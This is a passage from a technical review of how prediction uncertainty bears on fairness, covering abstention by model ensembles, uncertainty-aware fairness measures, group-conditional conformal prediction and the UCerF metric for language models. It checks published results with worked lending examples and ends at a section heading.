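| Number of models | Votes needed for a significant majority | Votes needed for a self-consistency of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |

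Suppose 60% of all possible models would approve Tom. A selective ensemble of several hundred models would almost always approve him, because that many models are enough to identify the majority with confidence. Cooper and colleagues object that a reliable majority can still be arbitrary, since 40% of the models would reject him. Under their rule, the lender would abstain however many models it trained. A selective ensemble suits a lender that wants to avoid giving Tom a different answer next month, while the stricter rule suits one that wants to avoid treating a narrow majority as a confident decision.

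In the experiments, selective ensembles of ten or more networks never contradicted each other on the test data. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and 3–6% of cases in the other datasets. With twenty networks, those rates fell to about 17% and 1–4%. Ensembles of five always abstained, as expected from the table. The guarantee doesn't rule out one ensemble deciding a case while another abstains, so a person could still get a loan from one version and a manual review from the next.

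The stricter rule can make the software abstain in most cases. With random forests on COMPAS, it abstained on 54% of defendants. Cooper and colleagues reduced this to about 11% by combining models into small ensembles and then taking a vote among the ensembles. On Adult, the single-stage version abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Reporting only the software's error rates would leave out what happens to the people on whom it abstains.

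A lender can also abstain much more often for one group than for another. If the lender in the example decided only on applicants with scores below 0.35 or above 0.65, it would decide on half of group A and nobody in group B.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements in the person's favour. Their lowest-risk policy classifies a prisoner as low-risk if any of the 78 systems does. Compared with the basic scoring systems, the policy cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting a tendency to overestimate risk, since the training data left out everyone released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended. A lender that copied the policy would approve anyone whom at least one of its models approved, and would have to accept more defaults.

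### Whether unfairness disappears

Cooper and colleagues make the much broader claim that most of the datasets researchers use to study fairness are "close-to-fair" once they account for arbitrary predictions, before anyone applies a fairness repair. The datasets include two sets of American mortgage applications with 244,107 and 576,978 records. Adult is one of only two exceptions. They argue that earlier studies found larger disparities because those studies tested only a few models, and that on small datasets each group's error rates vary widely from one model to the next.

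Gaps that favour different groups in different models cancel in the average, so one model can show a disparity that the training method doesn't produce consistently. But abstention contributes little to the result. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the published gap in false positives already averaged only 2.1 percentage points across the single models, and abstaining raised it to 3.0. A lender that uses one model exposes its applicants to that model's gap, whatever the average across models.

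A more serious problem is that the published "false positive rates" and "false negative rates" appear to be shares of each whole group. In each group, the two rates add up to the total error rate. That wouldn't normally happen with the usual definitions, which divide false positives by the number of people with a negative outcome and false negatives by the number with a positive one.

The usual rates can be recovered from the other published numbers. The logistic regression models predicted that 45.3% of non-white defendants would reoffend. If false positives made up 14.7% of the group, the other 30.6% were correct. The models missed another 18.3%, so 48.9% of the group reoffended and 51.1% did not. The usual false positive rate is then 14.7/51.1, or 29%. The same calculation gives the other rates:

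| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of the whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| False positive rate | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| False positive rate after abstaining | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| False negatives, share of the whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 |
| False negative rate | 37% | 53% | 16 |
| False negative rate after abstaining | 34% | 55% | 21 |

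If this reading is right, the models were not close to fair on COMPAS, and abstaining didn't help. On Adult, the correction changes which group is worse off. The random forests' published false negative figures are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. But far fewer women than men in the data have high incomes, so the models missed about 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. If the mortgage figures were calculated the same way, they need the same correction.

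Abstention can also widen the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Suppose a lender's model predicts yes for 50 out of 100 people in one group and 40 out of 100 in another. The lender sets aside 20 uncertain people from each group, 10 predicted yes and 10 predicted no. The rates among the rest are 40/80 and 30/80, so the gap grows from 10 points to 12.5. In general, removing a share $r$ of both groups in this way divides the gap by $1-r$. For logistic regression on COMPAS, where the abstention rate was about 23%, this would raise the gap from 14.5 to 18.8 points, close to the published 18.7. With random forests the gap grew from 13.0 to 24.3 points, while on Adult it fell from 20.0 to 17.1.

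### The FairlyUncertain benchmark

In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested both abstention methods on other models and reached a different conclusion about fairness. Five of their benchmark's ten datasets have yes-or-no outcomes: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records and ACS, a newer census dataset. The other five have numerical outcomes, such as law students' grades or medical costs.

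They require an uncertainty estimate to meet two conditions. The first is consistency, which means that a small change in how developers train the model should not change the estimate much. The second is calibration, which means that the estimate should match how much outcomes actually vary:

$$\text{Var}(Y \mid x, G) = \sigma^2$$

where $x$ is a person's features and $\sigma$ the estimated standard deviation. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that always reported zero uncertainty would be perfectly consistent but useless.

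To test consistency, Rosenblatt and Witter varied the maximum depth of the decision trees in their models and recorded how much each person's estimated uncertainty changed. To test calibration, they converted the estimates to probabilities and calculated the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most. Always predicting 50% gives a penalty of 0.69.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest variation for any person, ACS | Penalty, ACS | Penalty, COMPAS |
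|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ensemble's predictions | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Significance test from selective ensembles | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Disagreement between models' votes | 0.26 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Directly fitted probability | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last method trains one model to predict the probability $p$ of a positive outcome, then reports $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the uncertainty. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that this simple method is more consistent and better calibrated than the methods of Black and colleagues and of Cooper and colleagues.

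The calibration test partly compares two different kinds of uncertainty. Votes measure how much the models disagree, a kind of epistemic uncertainty, while the test measures how well an estimate predicts variation in the outcome, which is mostly aleatoric. If every model agrees, the conversion treats the prediction as certain, so each mistake incurs a huge penalty. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the vote-based estimates aren't standard deviations, and recommend a more general check that compares the uncertainty estimated for people with the actual spread of the errors. The vote-based estimates did poorly on that check too.

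A fitted probability also can't replace retraining. If a single model gave Maria and Tom their average score of 0.6, it would report the same uncertainty for both, about 0.49. The lender would not learn that Tom's loan depends on the choice of model.

The consistency result is a more direct problem for the vote-based methods. On the scale of this test, 0.45 and 0.26 are about as high as the two estimates can go, so for at least one person, changing the depth of the trees moved the estimate across almost its whole range. Such a change could turn a unanimous vote into an even split. But the figures describe only the least stable person in each dataset.

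### What abstention did to the parity gap

Rosenblatt and Witter then let each method abstain on up to a quarter of cases, choosing the rate that gave the best combination of error and two fairness gaps. These are the results for the ACS data, which they label as income in the results but as employment in the list of datasets:

| ACS | Error rate | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Cases kept |
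|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Random abstention | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 88% |
| Selective ensemble | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Self-consistency | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Fitted probability | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 83% |

Abstaining reduced the error rate but not the demographic parity gap, and it reduced the equalised odds gap no more than dropping people at random did. The differences between the gaps were well within the variation across repeated runs. A standard repair that sets a separate threshold for each group reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.03, with an error rate of 0.23.

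The error rate is 0.22 for everyone and 0.18 for the 83% whom the model kept, so it must be a little over 0.4 for the other 17%, assuming the underlying predictions are the same. Cooper and colleagues found a similar rate, close to 40%, among the people set aside in the Adult data. A loan officer who did no better than the model on the 17% would bring the overall error rate back to 0.22. Abstention improves decisions only if the reviewer has better information or judgement than the model.

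Rosenblatt and Witter present their result as directly opposed to one of the main claims of Cooper and colleagues, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Cooper and colleagues claim near-fairness in error rates, while the benchmark's clearest finding concerns the rate of positive predictions. Their appendix tables mostly agree with that finding. They also use an unusual definition of error rates, counting errors as a share of the whole group, which makes gaps look smaller and could account for much of the remaining difference.

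The studies also used different comparisons. Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, looked for disparities that persisted, and sometimes abstained on more than half of a dataset. Rosenblatt and Witter started from ordinary single models and never abstained on more than a quarter of cases. Neither approach is likely to equalise the groups' positive prediction rates if their base rates differ, because more accurate predictions move the gap between prediction rates towards the gap between base rates.

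### Adding uncertainty to the fairness measure

For models that predict quantities, Rosenblatt and Witter recommend reporting the uncertainty with each prediction, and they propose a fairness measure that uses both. Ordinary demographic parity requires the groups' predictions to have the same distribution. Uncertainty-aware statistical parity replaces each prediction $\mu$ with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then compares the distributions of the draws across groups. They measure the difference by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distribution curves.

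Accounting for uncertainty matters because predictions usually vary less than outcomes. If a model has little information besides group membership, it may predict about 3.0 for everyone in one group and 3.1 for everyone in the other. The distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions would then be close to its maximum of 1, although their actual grades might overlap almost completely.

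| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Law School | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 0.484 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary predictions | 0.965 | 0.404 |
| Predictions after the best fairness repair | 0.888 | 0.357 |
| Ensemble, with its uncertainty added | 0.939 | 0.389 |
| Fitted normal distribution, with its uncertainty added | 0.196 | 0.096 |

Rosenblatt and Witter describe the fall from 0.965 to 0.196 as a substantial improvement in fairness without any explicit fairness intervention. But the rows use different measures, since the last two include added noise and those for the ordinary and repaired predictions don't. The ensemble scores badly because its members barely disagree, so the calculation adds little noise.

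Adding noise lowers the distance automatically. Take two groups with normally distributed predictions, means one unit apart and a standard deviation of $s$. The distance is

$$D = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2s}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. With $s = 0.5$, the distance is 0.68. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises $s$ to $\sqrt{0.25+1} = 1.12$, and the distance falls to 0.35. With a noise level of 10 it would be 0.04. The means are one unit apart in every case, and a lender that set a cutoff on the original predictions would make exactly the same decisions. A developer could therefore pass the test by exaggerating the uncertainty. The earth mover's distance would not fall in this example. It would stay at 1, because every person in one group is still matched with someone one unit away in the other.

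Calibration offers some protection against this. If the estimated distributions are correct, drawing a value for each person reproduces the group's actual outcomes, so the distance should be about the same as for the outcomes. For Law School it should be near 0.484, so 0.196 is far too low. On all five datasets of this kind, the fitted normal distributions gave a smaller distance than the real outcomes did. In Law School and Twins, ordinary predictions exaggerated the difference between the groups, and the uncertainty-aware version understated it. An auditor who uses the measure should also report the distance for the outcomes and for the unsmoothed predictions.

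### Ranking people by the chance that they deserve it

Random draws would describe real decisions if the lender used them to decide. Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that in some cases it should. They start from the axiom that if A has at least as much merit as B with probability $\rho$, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. Merit here means what the decision-maker wants to know, such as future job performance, and grades and test scores are only evidence of it.

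Suppose the lender has one discounted loan to offer and believes there is a 60% chance that A is the better borrower. Ranking by expected merit gives the loan to A every time. Under the axiom, A should get it 60% of the time and B 40%. Thompson sampling is a general way to do this. It draws a plausible level of merit for every person from the distribution that the evidence supports, then ranks people by the draws. Each person's chance of getting a given rank then equals the probability that they deserve it.

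But the lender then picks the better borrower 52% of the time instead of 60%. Singh and colleagues allow a compromise, set by a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. A ranking is $\phi$-fair if everyone's chance of being among the top $k$ is at least $\phi$ times the probability that they belong there. With $\phi = 0.5$, B must get the loan at least 20% of the time, and the lender picks the better borrower 56% of the time. For longer rankings, they give an algorithm that finds the most useful ranking for any required $\phi$. In tests on film recommendations and on a system that recommended papers to people at a 2020 conference, they found that rankings could be much fairer and still almost as useful to users.

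Film recommendations are an easy case, because the system ranks the same films repeatedly and each gets a turn. Singh and colleagues accept that a job or a loan is different. Two equally good applicants have the same chance before a coin toss, but only one gets the loan. It is also hard to check that a single decision was truly random. They reply that choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is essentially random too, but easier to defend. This may not persuade the people affected, who often dislike randomisation, according to research cited by Singh and Castillo.

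The method also depends on the estimated distribution of merit. If the estimates are biased against a group, the lottery will be too. Singh and colleagues argue that disputes should focus on these estimates because an auditor can examine them openly. If the lender knows less about group B, wider estimates for that group will give its members a greater chance of being ranked at the top than a ranking by averages would, but also a greater chance of being ranked at the bottom.

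In one respect, the lottery resembles the problem that Cooper and colleagues want to remove. A lender that picked one of the five models at random would have a 60% chance of approving Tom. But those odds come from the training samples and the threshold, and needn't match the chance that Tom deserves the loan more than someone else. Once the lender has chosen a model, Tom gets the same answer every time he applies, so he doesn't get the repeated chances that make a lottery easier to accept.

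## Giving each group prediction ranges that are equally reliable

Uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Bayesian networks can be wrong by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each prediction from any trained model a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, called coverage. Each range describes one person's outcome, unlike the error margins around a fairness gap.

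### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the lender has a model that predicts how much an applicant can afford to repay each month. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ past borrowers whose records played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Measure how wrong the model was about each of them.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1) \times 0.9$, rounded up. This is the cutoff.
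4. Add the cutoff to each new prediction and subtract it, to get the top and bottom of the range.

With nine borrowers and errors of £10, £20, £30, £40, £50, £60, £80, £100 and £150, the position is 9, so every new range is the prediction plus or minus £150. If a new applicant comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten errors. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a worse model produces wider ranges. With fewer than nine borrowers, only an infinitely wide range would guarantee 90%.

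For yes-or-no and other categorical outcomes, the error is usually 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. The prediction set then contains every answer whose error would be within the cutoff. In the lending example, calibrating on the 1,200 records gives a cutoff of 0.6, so a set includes any outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.4. Applicants who score 0.8 get the set "repay", those who score 0.2 get "default", and those who score 0.4 or 0.6 get both. Half of group A gets a single answer, and coverage in that group is 95%. Everyone in group B gets both answers, so coverage is 100% but the sets are useless to the lender.

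The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on test data from the same source, but coverage fell to between 21% and 25% on a separate set of hospital records. A lender that calibrates only on approved borrowers could have a similar problem when it applies the ranges to all applicants.

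Coverage is also an average over many people and isn't guaranteed for any one of them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that medical researchers have sometimes mistakenly described conformal sets as "personalised" uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data.

### How 90% overall can be 80% for one group

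Suppose the lender now calibrates on all its borrowers together and gets a cutoff of £100. Group A has 1,000 applicants and 92% of their ranges contain the truth. Group B has 200 and the figure is 80%. Overall coverage is

$$\frac{920 + 160}{1{,}200} = 90\%$$

The lender's ranges achieve the promised coverage on average, but they miss a fifth of group B. Coverage is ten percentage points too low for the 200 people in that group, which is exactly balanced by the two extra points for the other 1,000 people. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that under a pooled cutoff these gains and losses, weighted by group size, always cancel, apart from small effects of ties and sampling. A pooled guarantee, like overall accuracy, can therefore hide poor results for one group, and the smaller the group, the worse its coverage can be before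 anyone notices.

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalised coverage as the remedy. The lender repeats steps 2 to 4 separately for each group, so that each has its own cutoff. If group $a$ has $m$ people in the calibration set and no two errors are tied, then

$$0.9 \;\le\; P(\text{range contains the truth} \mid G=a) \;\le\; 0.9 + \frac{1}{m+1}$$

If the errors in the example follow bell curves, group A's range narrows from ±£100 to ±£94 and group B's widens to ±£128.

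Romano and colleagues tested the method on survey data from 15,656 Americans, predicting how much medical care each person used. They also tried adaptive ranges, where the model estimates a low and a high value for each person and the conformal step then adjusts both.

| | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Average width, non-white | Average width, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
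| Fixed width, by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Adaptive, pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Adaptive, by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Here the white group was harder to predict and got the wider ranges. The adaptive ranges had almost equal coverage even with a pooled cutoff, because they were already wider for people who were harder to predict. All the ranges were very wide, though. The widths are on a logarithmic scale, so a width of 3.15 means the top of the range is about 23 times the bottom.

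Each group also needs enough calibration data, because the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the lender might have drawn, and the lender has only one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. With that many, the true coverage is very likely to be between 88% and 92%. The corresponding 95% range is about 86% to 94% for group B's 200 applicants, and would be about 80% to 97% for 40 applicants. With only 40, an unlucky calibration set could leave group B no better off under separate calibration than under the pooled cutoff.

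Equal coverage also treats all misses alike. Suppose half of each group repays. In group A, the prediction sets include the true outcome for 95% of repayers and 85% of defaulters. In group B, they include it for 85% of repayers and 95% of defaulters. Coverage is 90% in both groups, but repayers in group B are three times as likely as those in group A to get a set that leaves out repayment. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) therefore requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage across the groups as a whole. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) adapts several common parity criteria to prediction sets by comparing how often a particular answer appears in each group's sets.

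### Groups that overlap

Separate calibration works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. A woman in group B needs a range that is reliable both for women and for group B. The lender could calibrate every combination separately, but many combinations would have too few people. The lender could also use the largest cutoff among her groups, which preserves the guarantee for each group but makes some ranges wider than necessary.

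*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) compared these two options in a simulation with three overlapping labels, which form eight combinations. With 100 calibration cases and independent labels, calibrating each combination separately gave prediction sets that averaged 6.3 of the eight possible answers. Nearly half of the combinations had so little data that the method used the largest possible cutoff. Using the largest cutoff from the overlapping groups instead reduced the average to 4.6.

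A more flexible approach fits one formula for the cutoff, with a term for each group. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a basic guarantee for this approach, but the shortfall it allows is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it could be ten times as large for a group that makes up 5% of applicants as for one that makes up 50%. A randomised method by Isaac Gibbs and others achieves exactly 90% on average for every listed group, but can take much more computation. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to groups defined partly by the outcome, such as repayers in group B.

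All of these methods need a list of groups. In *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, Zhou and Sesia instead use the data to find the groups the model serves worst, and equalise coverage only for them. This keeps the prediction sets smaller for everyone else.

### Experiments with people

Lenders and doctors eventually have to choose one answer, so how they use a prediction set is what matters to the people affected. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this on 600 paid volunteers, with 200 assigned to each of three tasks. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 options), to identify a person's occupation from a short biography (10 options), and to recognise the emotion in a voice recording (8 options). The people in the photographs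 were grouped by age, and the people in the biographies and recordings by gender.

For each task, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 50 volunteers to each of four conditions. Volunteers in one condition had no help. The others saw prediction sets with a target coverage of 90%, made, depending on the condition, with a pooled cutoff, a separate cutoff for each group, or average-k, a non-conformal method that aims for a chosen average set size across everyone. After 20 practice questions, each volunteer answered 50 more, for a total of 30,000 responses across all tasks.

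They measured each group's benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. If volunteers are right 60% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.4 means they are right 68% of the time with the sets. The last column below shows the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, so 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap, points | Gap in average set size | Largest benefit ÷ smallest |
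|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | By group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | By group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Voices | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | By group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

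In all three tasks, equalising coverage made the benefits more unequal than pooling did. With separate cutoffs for the photographs, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for young people and fell by 9% for older people, although the fall was not statistically significant. Unaided volunteers had already done worse on the same age groups as the model, so the sets widened an existing gap in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues explain that the method has to add answers to a difficult group's sets to raise its coverage, and longer lists help people less.

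They recommend equal set sizes instead, but the evidence for this is weaker. None of their methods made set sizes equal across groups, so they could only observe that unequal sizes and unequal benefits tended to occur together. The biographies were a clear exception, because average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men but the benefits were as unequal as with separate cutoffs. For the photographs, average-k had a larger size gap than pooling but more equal benefits.

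The ratios are also uncertain. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, and the results table gives no error margins for the ratios. Like other comparisons of the best and worst groups, the ratios also tend to come out too high. The agreement between the three tasks is more persuasive than any single ratio.

A ratio above 1 doesn't always mean a wider gap in final accuracy, either, since sets that mostly helped the worse-off group would also push the ratio above 1. Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a general measure of decision quality because it ignores how harmful different mistakes are. They add that a set doesn't show which of its answers is most likely, so it is unclear how a person should choose among them. The volunteers saw no probabilities, and adding them might change the results.

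### Follow-up work

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the experiments with older language models, such as GPT-4o-mini, in place of volunteers. This allowed them to test five conformal methods and add a task on predicting income. Separate cutoffs again gave more unequal benefits than a pooled one, but the size of the difference was not the same. With volunteers, the largest benefit in the biography task exceeded the smallest by 12% with a pooled cutoff and 33% with separate cutoffs. With language models, the figures were 6.9% and 8.1%.

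In all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with smaller gaps in set size and less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps. Liu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prioritise equal set size. But the methods that reduced one gap mostly increased the other, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The trends are also rough because each task had only five methods.

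Their preferred method, label-clustered conformal prediction, sorts the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and calculates a cutoff for each cluster without using group membership. The same cutoffs apply to everyone. In their tests it gave a better balance of helpfulness and equality than the alternatives. A method that limits set size directly had the most equal benefits for photographs and biographies, but its sets were larger on average and helped less.

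Gao and colleagues have since proved that equal coverage and equal average set size can't in general both hold when outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others. In the lending example, giving everyone a range of ±£100 makes the widths equal, but coverage is 92% for one group and 80% for the other, and correcting the coverage makes the widths unequal.

But the conflict can be very small. Gao and colleagues also used biographies with ten occupations, and switching from a pooled cutoff to separate ones changed the average set size by only about 0.005 answers. In the experiment with volunteers, separate cutoffs left a size gap of 0.43. The two studies used different models and different measures of error. The model in the volunteer experiment was right 79% of the time and needed about 1.7 answers per set, while Gao and colleagues' model needed barely more than one. When a model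 can usually reach 90% coverage with a single answer, set sizes can't differ much.

### Choosing between equal coverage and equal size

For someone in group B, the choice of standard can decide whether they get a loan. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, are both predicted to afford £500 a month, and the lender approves a loan only if the bottom of the range covers the payments. For a loan that costs £390 a month:

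| | Bottom of range, A | Bottom of range, B | Decision | Applicants who can afford less than the bottom of their range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | £406 | £372 | Only A gets the loan | 5% in each group |
| Equal width | £400 | £400 | Both get the loan | 4% in A, 10% in B |

If the prediction ranges have equal coverage, the applicant from group B is denied the loan because the model is less precise for that group. If the ranges have equal width instead, the applicant gets the loan, but group B's ranges contain the true outcome less often than the 90% the lender states, and more of the group's members end up with payments they can't afford.

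Wider sets can also cause delays. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) considers systems that decide a case automatically if its set contains one answer and otherwise send it to a human reviewer. In the lending example, half of group A and all of group B would go to review, as under the earlier abstention rule.

Romano and colleagues defend unequal widths as useful information. A wider range shows that the model's predictions are less certain for that group, which could prompt the lender to collect better data. Forcing the widths to match would hide the problem. The lender could also equalize the widths without helping anyone, by widening group A's ranges to ±£128. This would raise group A's coverage to about 98% and do nothing for group B.

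Even measuring a size gap can be difficult. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B work in occupations that are easy to predict. In those jobs, the average set has 1.2 answers for group A and 1.0 for group B. In other jobs, the averages are 3.0 and 2.6. Group B's sets are smaller on average in both kinds of job but larger overall (2.28 against 1.56), because more of its members have jobs that are hard to predict. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), also by Gao, Liu and colleagues, proposes reweighting the groups to make them more comparable before measuring the gap. It also warns that equal coverage between women and men can hide large coverage gaps within occupations, and offers a way to reduce those gaps while keeping the guarantee for each group.

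Equal coverage is the better standard for what a lender tells people about reliability, because a stated 90% should be true for every group. But equal coverage isn't evidence that decisions based on the ranges will be fair, as the experiments with volunteers show. Equal range size is less useful as a target than as a check, since a difference in size shows which group may get less help. Only a test of the actual decisions can show whether it does. Separate cutoffs also require the lender to know and use each person's group, which the law sometimes forbids. More informative features for group B would avoid much of the conflict between equal coverage and equal size. If they reduced the model's typical error for the group by about 27%, a range of ±£94 would give both groups 90% coverage.

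## Measuring uncertainty gaps in language models

Lenders and employers have also begun to use language models to read applications and recommend decisions. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

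Correctness is a coarse measure of fairness because it can hide gaps in a model's uncertainty. For example, a model asked who "his" refers to in "The engineer thanked the nurse for his help" might give "nurse" a probability of 0.6 and "engineer" 0.4, but 0.9 and 0.1 if the pronoun is "her". The most likely answer is right both times, so an auditor who looks only at top answers finds no gap. But a user who gets answers sampled at temperature 1 will see a wrong one 40% of the time for "his" and 10% of the time for "her".

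### Scoring confidence and correctness together

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* proposes a measure called UCerF that picks up this difference. It starts from perplexity, which is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of answers the model is hesitating between. With $k$ possible answers, it is 1 if the model is certain and $k$ if every answer is equally likely. The certainty $c$ reverses this and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

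$$c = \frac{k - \text{perplexity}}{k-1}$$

The desirability $D$ of an answer is $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong, so it runs from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). UCerF compares the two versions of a sentence and averages the result over all the pairs:

$$\text{UCerF} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|D_{\text{her}} - D_{\text{his}}|$$

In the nurse example, a probability of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 1.38 and a certainty of 0.62. A probability of 0.6 gives a perplexity of 1.96 and a certainty of 0.04. UCerF is therefore 0.71, while the accuracy gap is zero. Unlike a ratio of the groups' uncertainties, UCerF also depends on whether the answers are right.

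| Probability of the right answer, "her" and "his" | Gap in top answers | Gap in sampled answers | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 30 points | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 20 points | 0.84 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 points | 20 points | 0.96 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 points | 80 points | 0.38 |

Comparing top answers exaggerates the modest difference in the fourth row. UCerF corrects this, but arguably too much, because certainty barely changes when the probabilities are near one half. The third and fourth rows have the same gap in sampled answers, but the third row's UCerF score drops by 0.16 and the fourth's by only 0.04. When there are two possible answers, the plain difference between the probabilities is easier to interpret.

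### Ten open models on SynthBias

Researchers had long tested how models link pronouns to occupations with WinoBias, a set of about 3,200 sentences, only four of which mention both a nurse and a physician. SynthBias, introduced with UCerF, is a larger set. GPT-4o wrote its sentences about pairs of occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female according to US labour statistics. Human annotators removed sentences that were incoherent or wrongly classified as clear or ambiguous, and the researchers then added a copy of each remaining sentence with the pronoun swapped. Of the 31,756 sentences in the final set, 17,624 have one right answer and 14,132 are ambiguous.

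In one sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. Falcon-40B, an open model, gave "nurse" a probability of 83% and "physician" 2% when the pronoun was "her", but 39% and 37% when it was "his". The model's top answer is "nurse" both times, which is correct, so equalised odds shows no difference, but the UCerF score for the pair is only 0.55.

These results cover all the sentences with a right answer. Equalised odds here is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so a lower value is fairer, while a higher UCerF is fairer.

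| Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 64.5% | 0.341 | 0.815 |
| Falcon-40B | 84.0% | 0.253 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.4% | – | 0.784 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 85.1% | 0.238 | 0.749 |
| Falcon-7B | 70.4% | 0.345 | 0.743 |
| AmberSafe | 70.7% | 0.294 | 0.736 |
| Pythia-12B | 73.9% | 0.389 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | – | 0.719 |
| AmberChat | 70.4% | 0.387 | 0.711 |
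| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 0.309 | 0.678 |

The dashes replace two figures that must be mistakes, since the published table repeats the Llama models' accuracy in the column for equalised odds.

Mistral-7B is fourth of the remaining eight on equalised odds but last of all ten on UCerF. The researchers attribute this to the model being confident even when it was wrong. That fits the WinoBias results, where its perplexity of 1.20 was the second lowest. But its listed perplexity on SynthBias is 1.467, in the middle of the range and identical to AmberChat's. Either that figure is another misprint or overconfidence doesn't explain the result. The low ranking seems more robust, because Mistral-7B also came last of eight models when the researchers replaced perplexity with each of two other measures of uncertainty. Pythia-1B's ranking was less stable, first with one measure and sixth with the other.

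Pythia-1B's first place also shows that a model can get a high UCerF by performing poorly at the task. On a three-option multiple-choice version of WinoBias, it was right 34% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, and its UCerF was 0.999. The researchers suggest multiplying UCerF by accuracy, which moves Pythia-1B from first to fifth of eight on SynthBias. Reporting UCerF and accuracy side by side would also reveal this problem and show which of the two is low.

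These were already modest models in 2025. The results are useful for understanding the measure, but not for judging the systems people use now.

### Equal certainty can hide a stereotype

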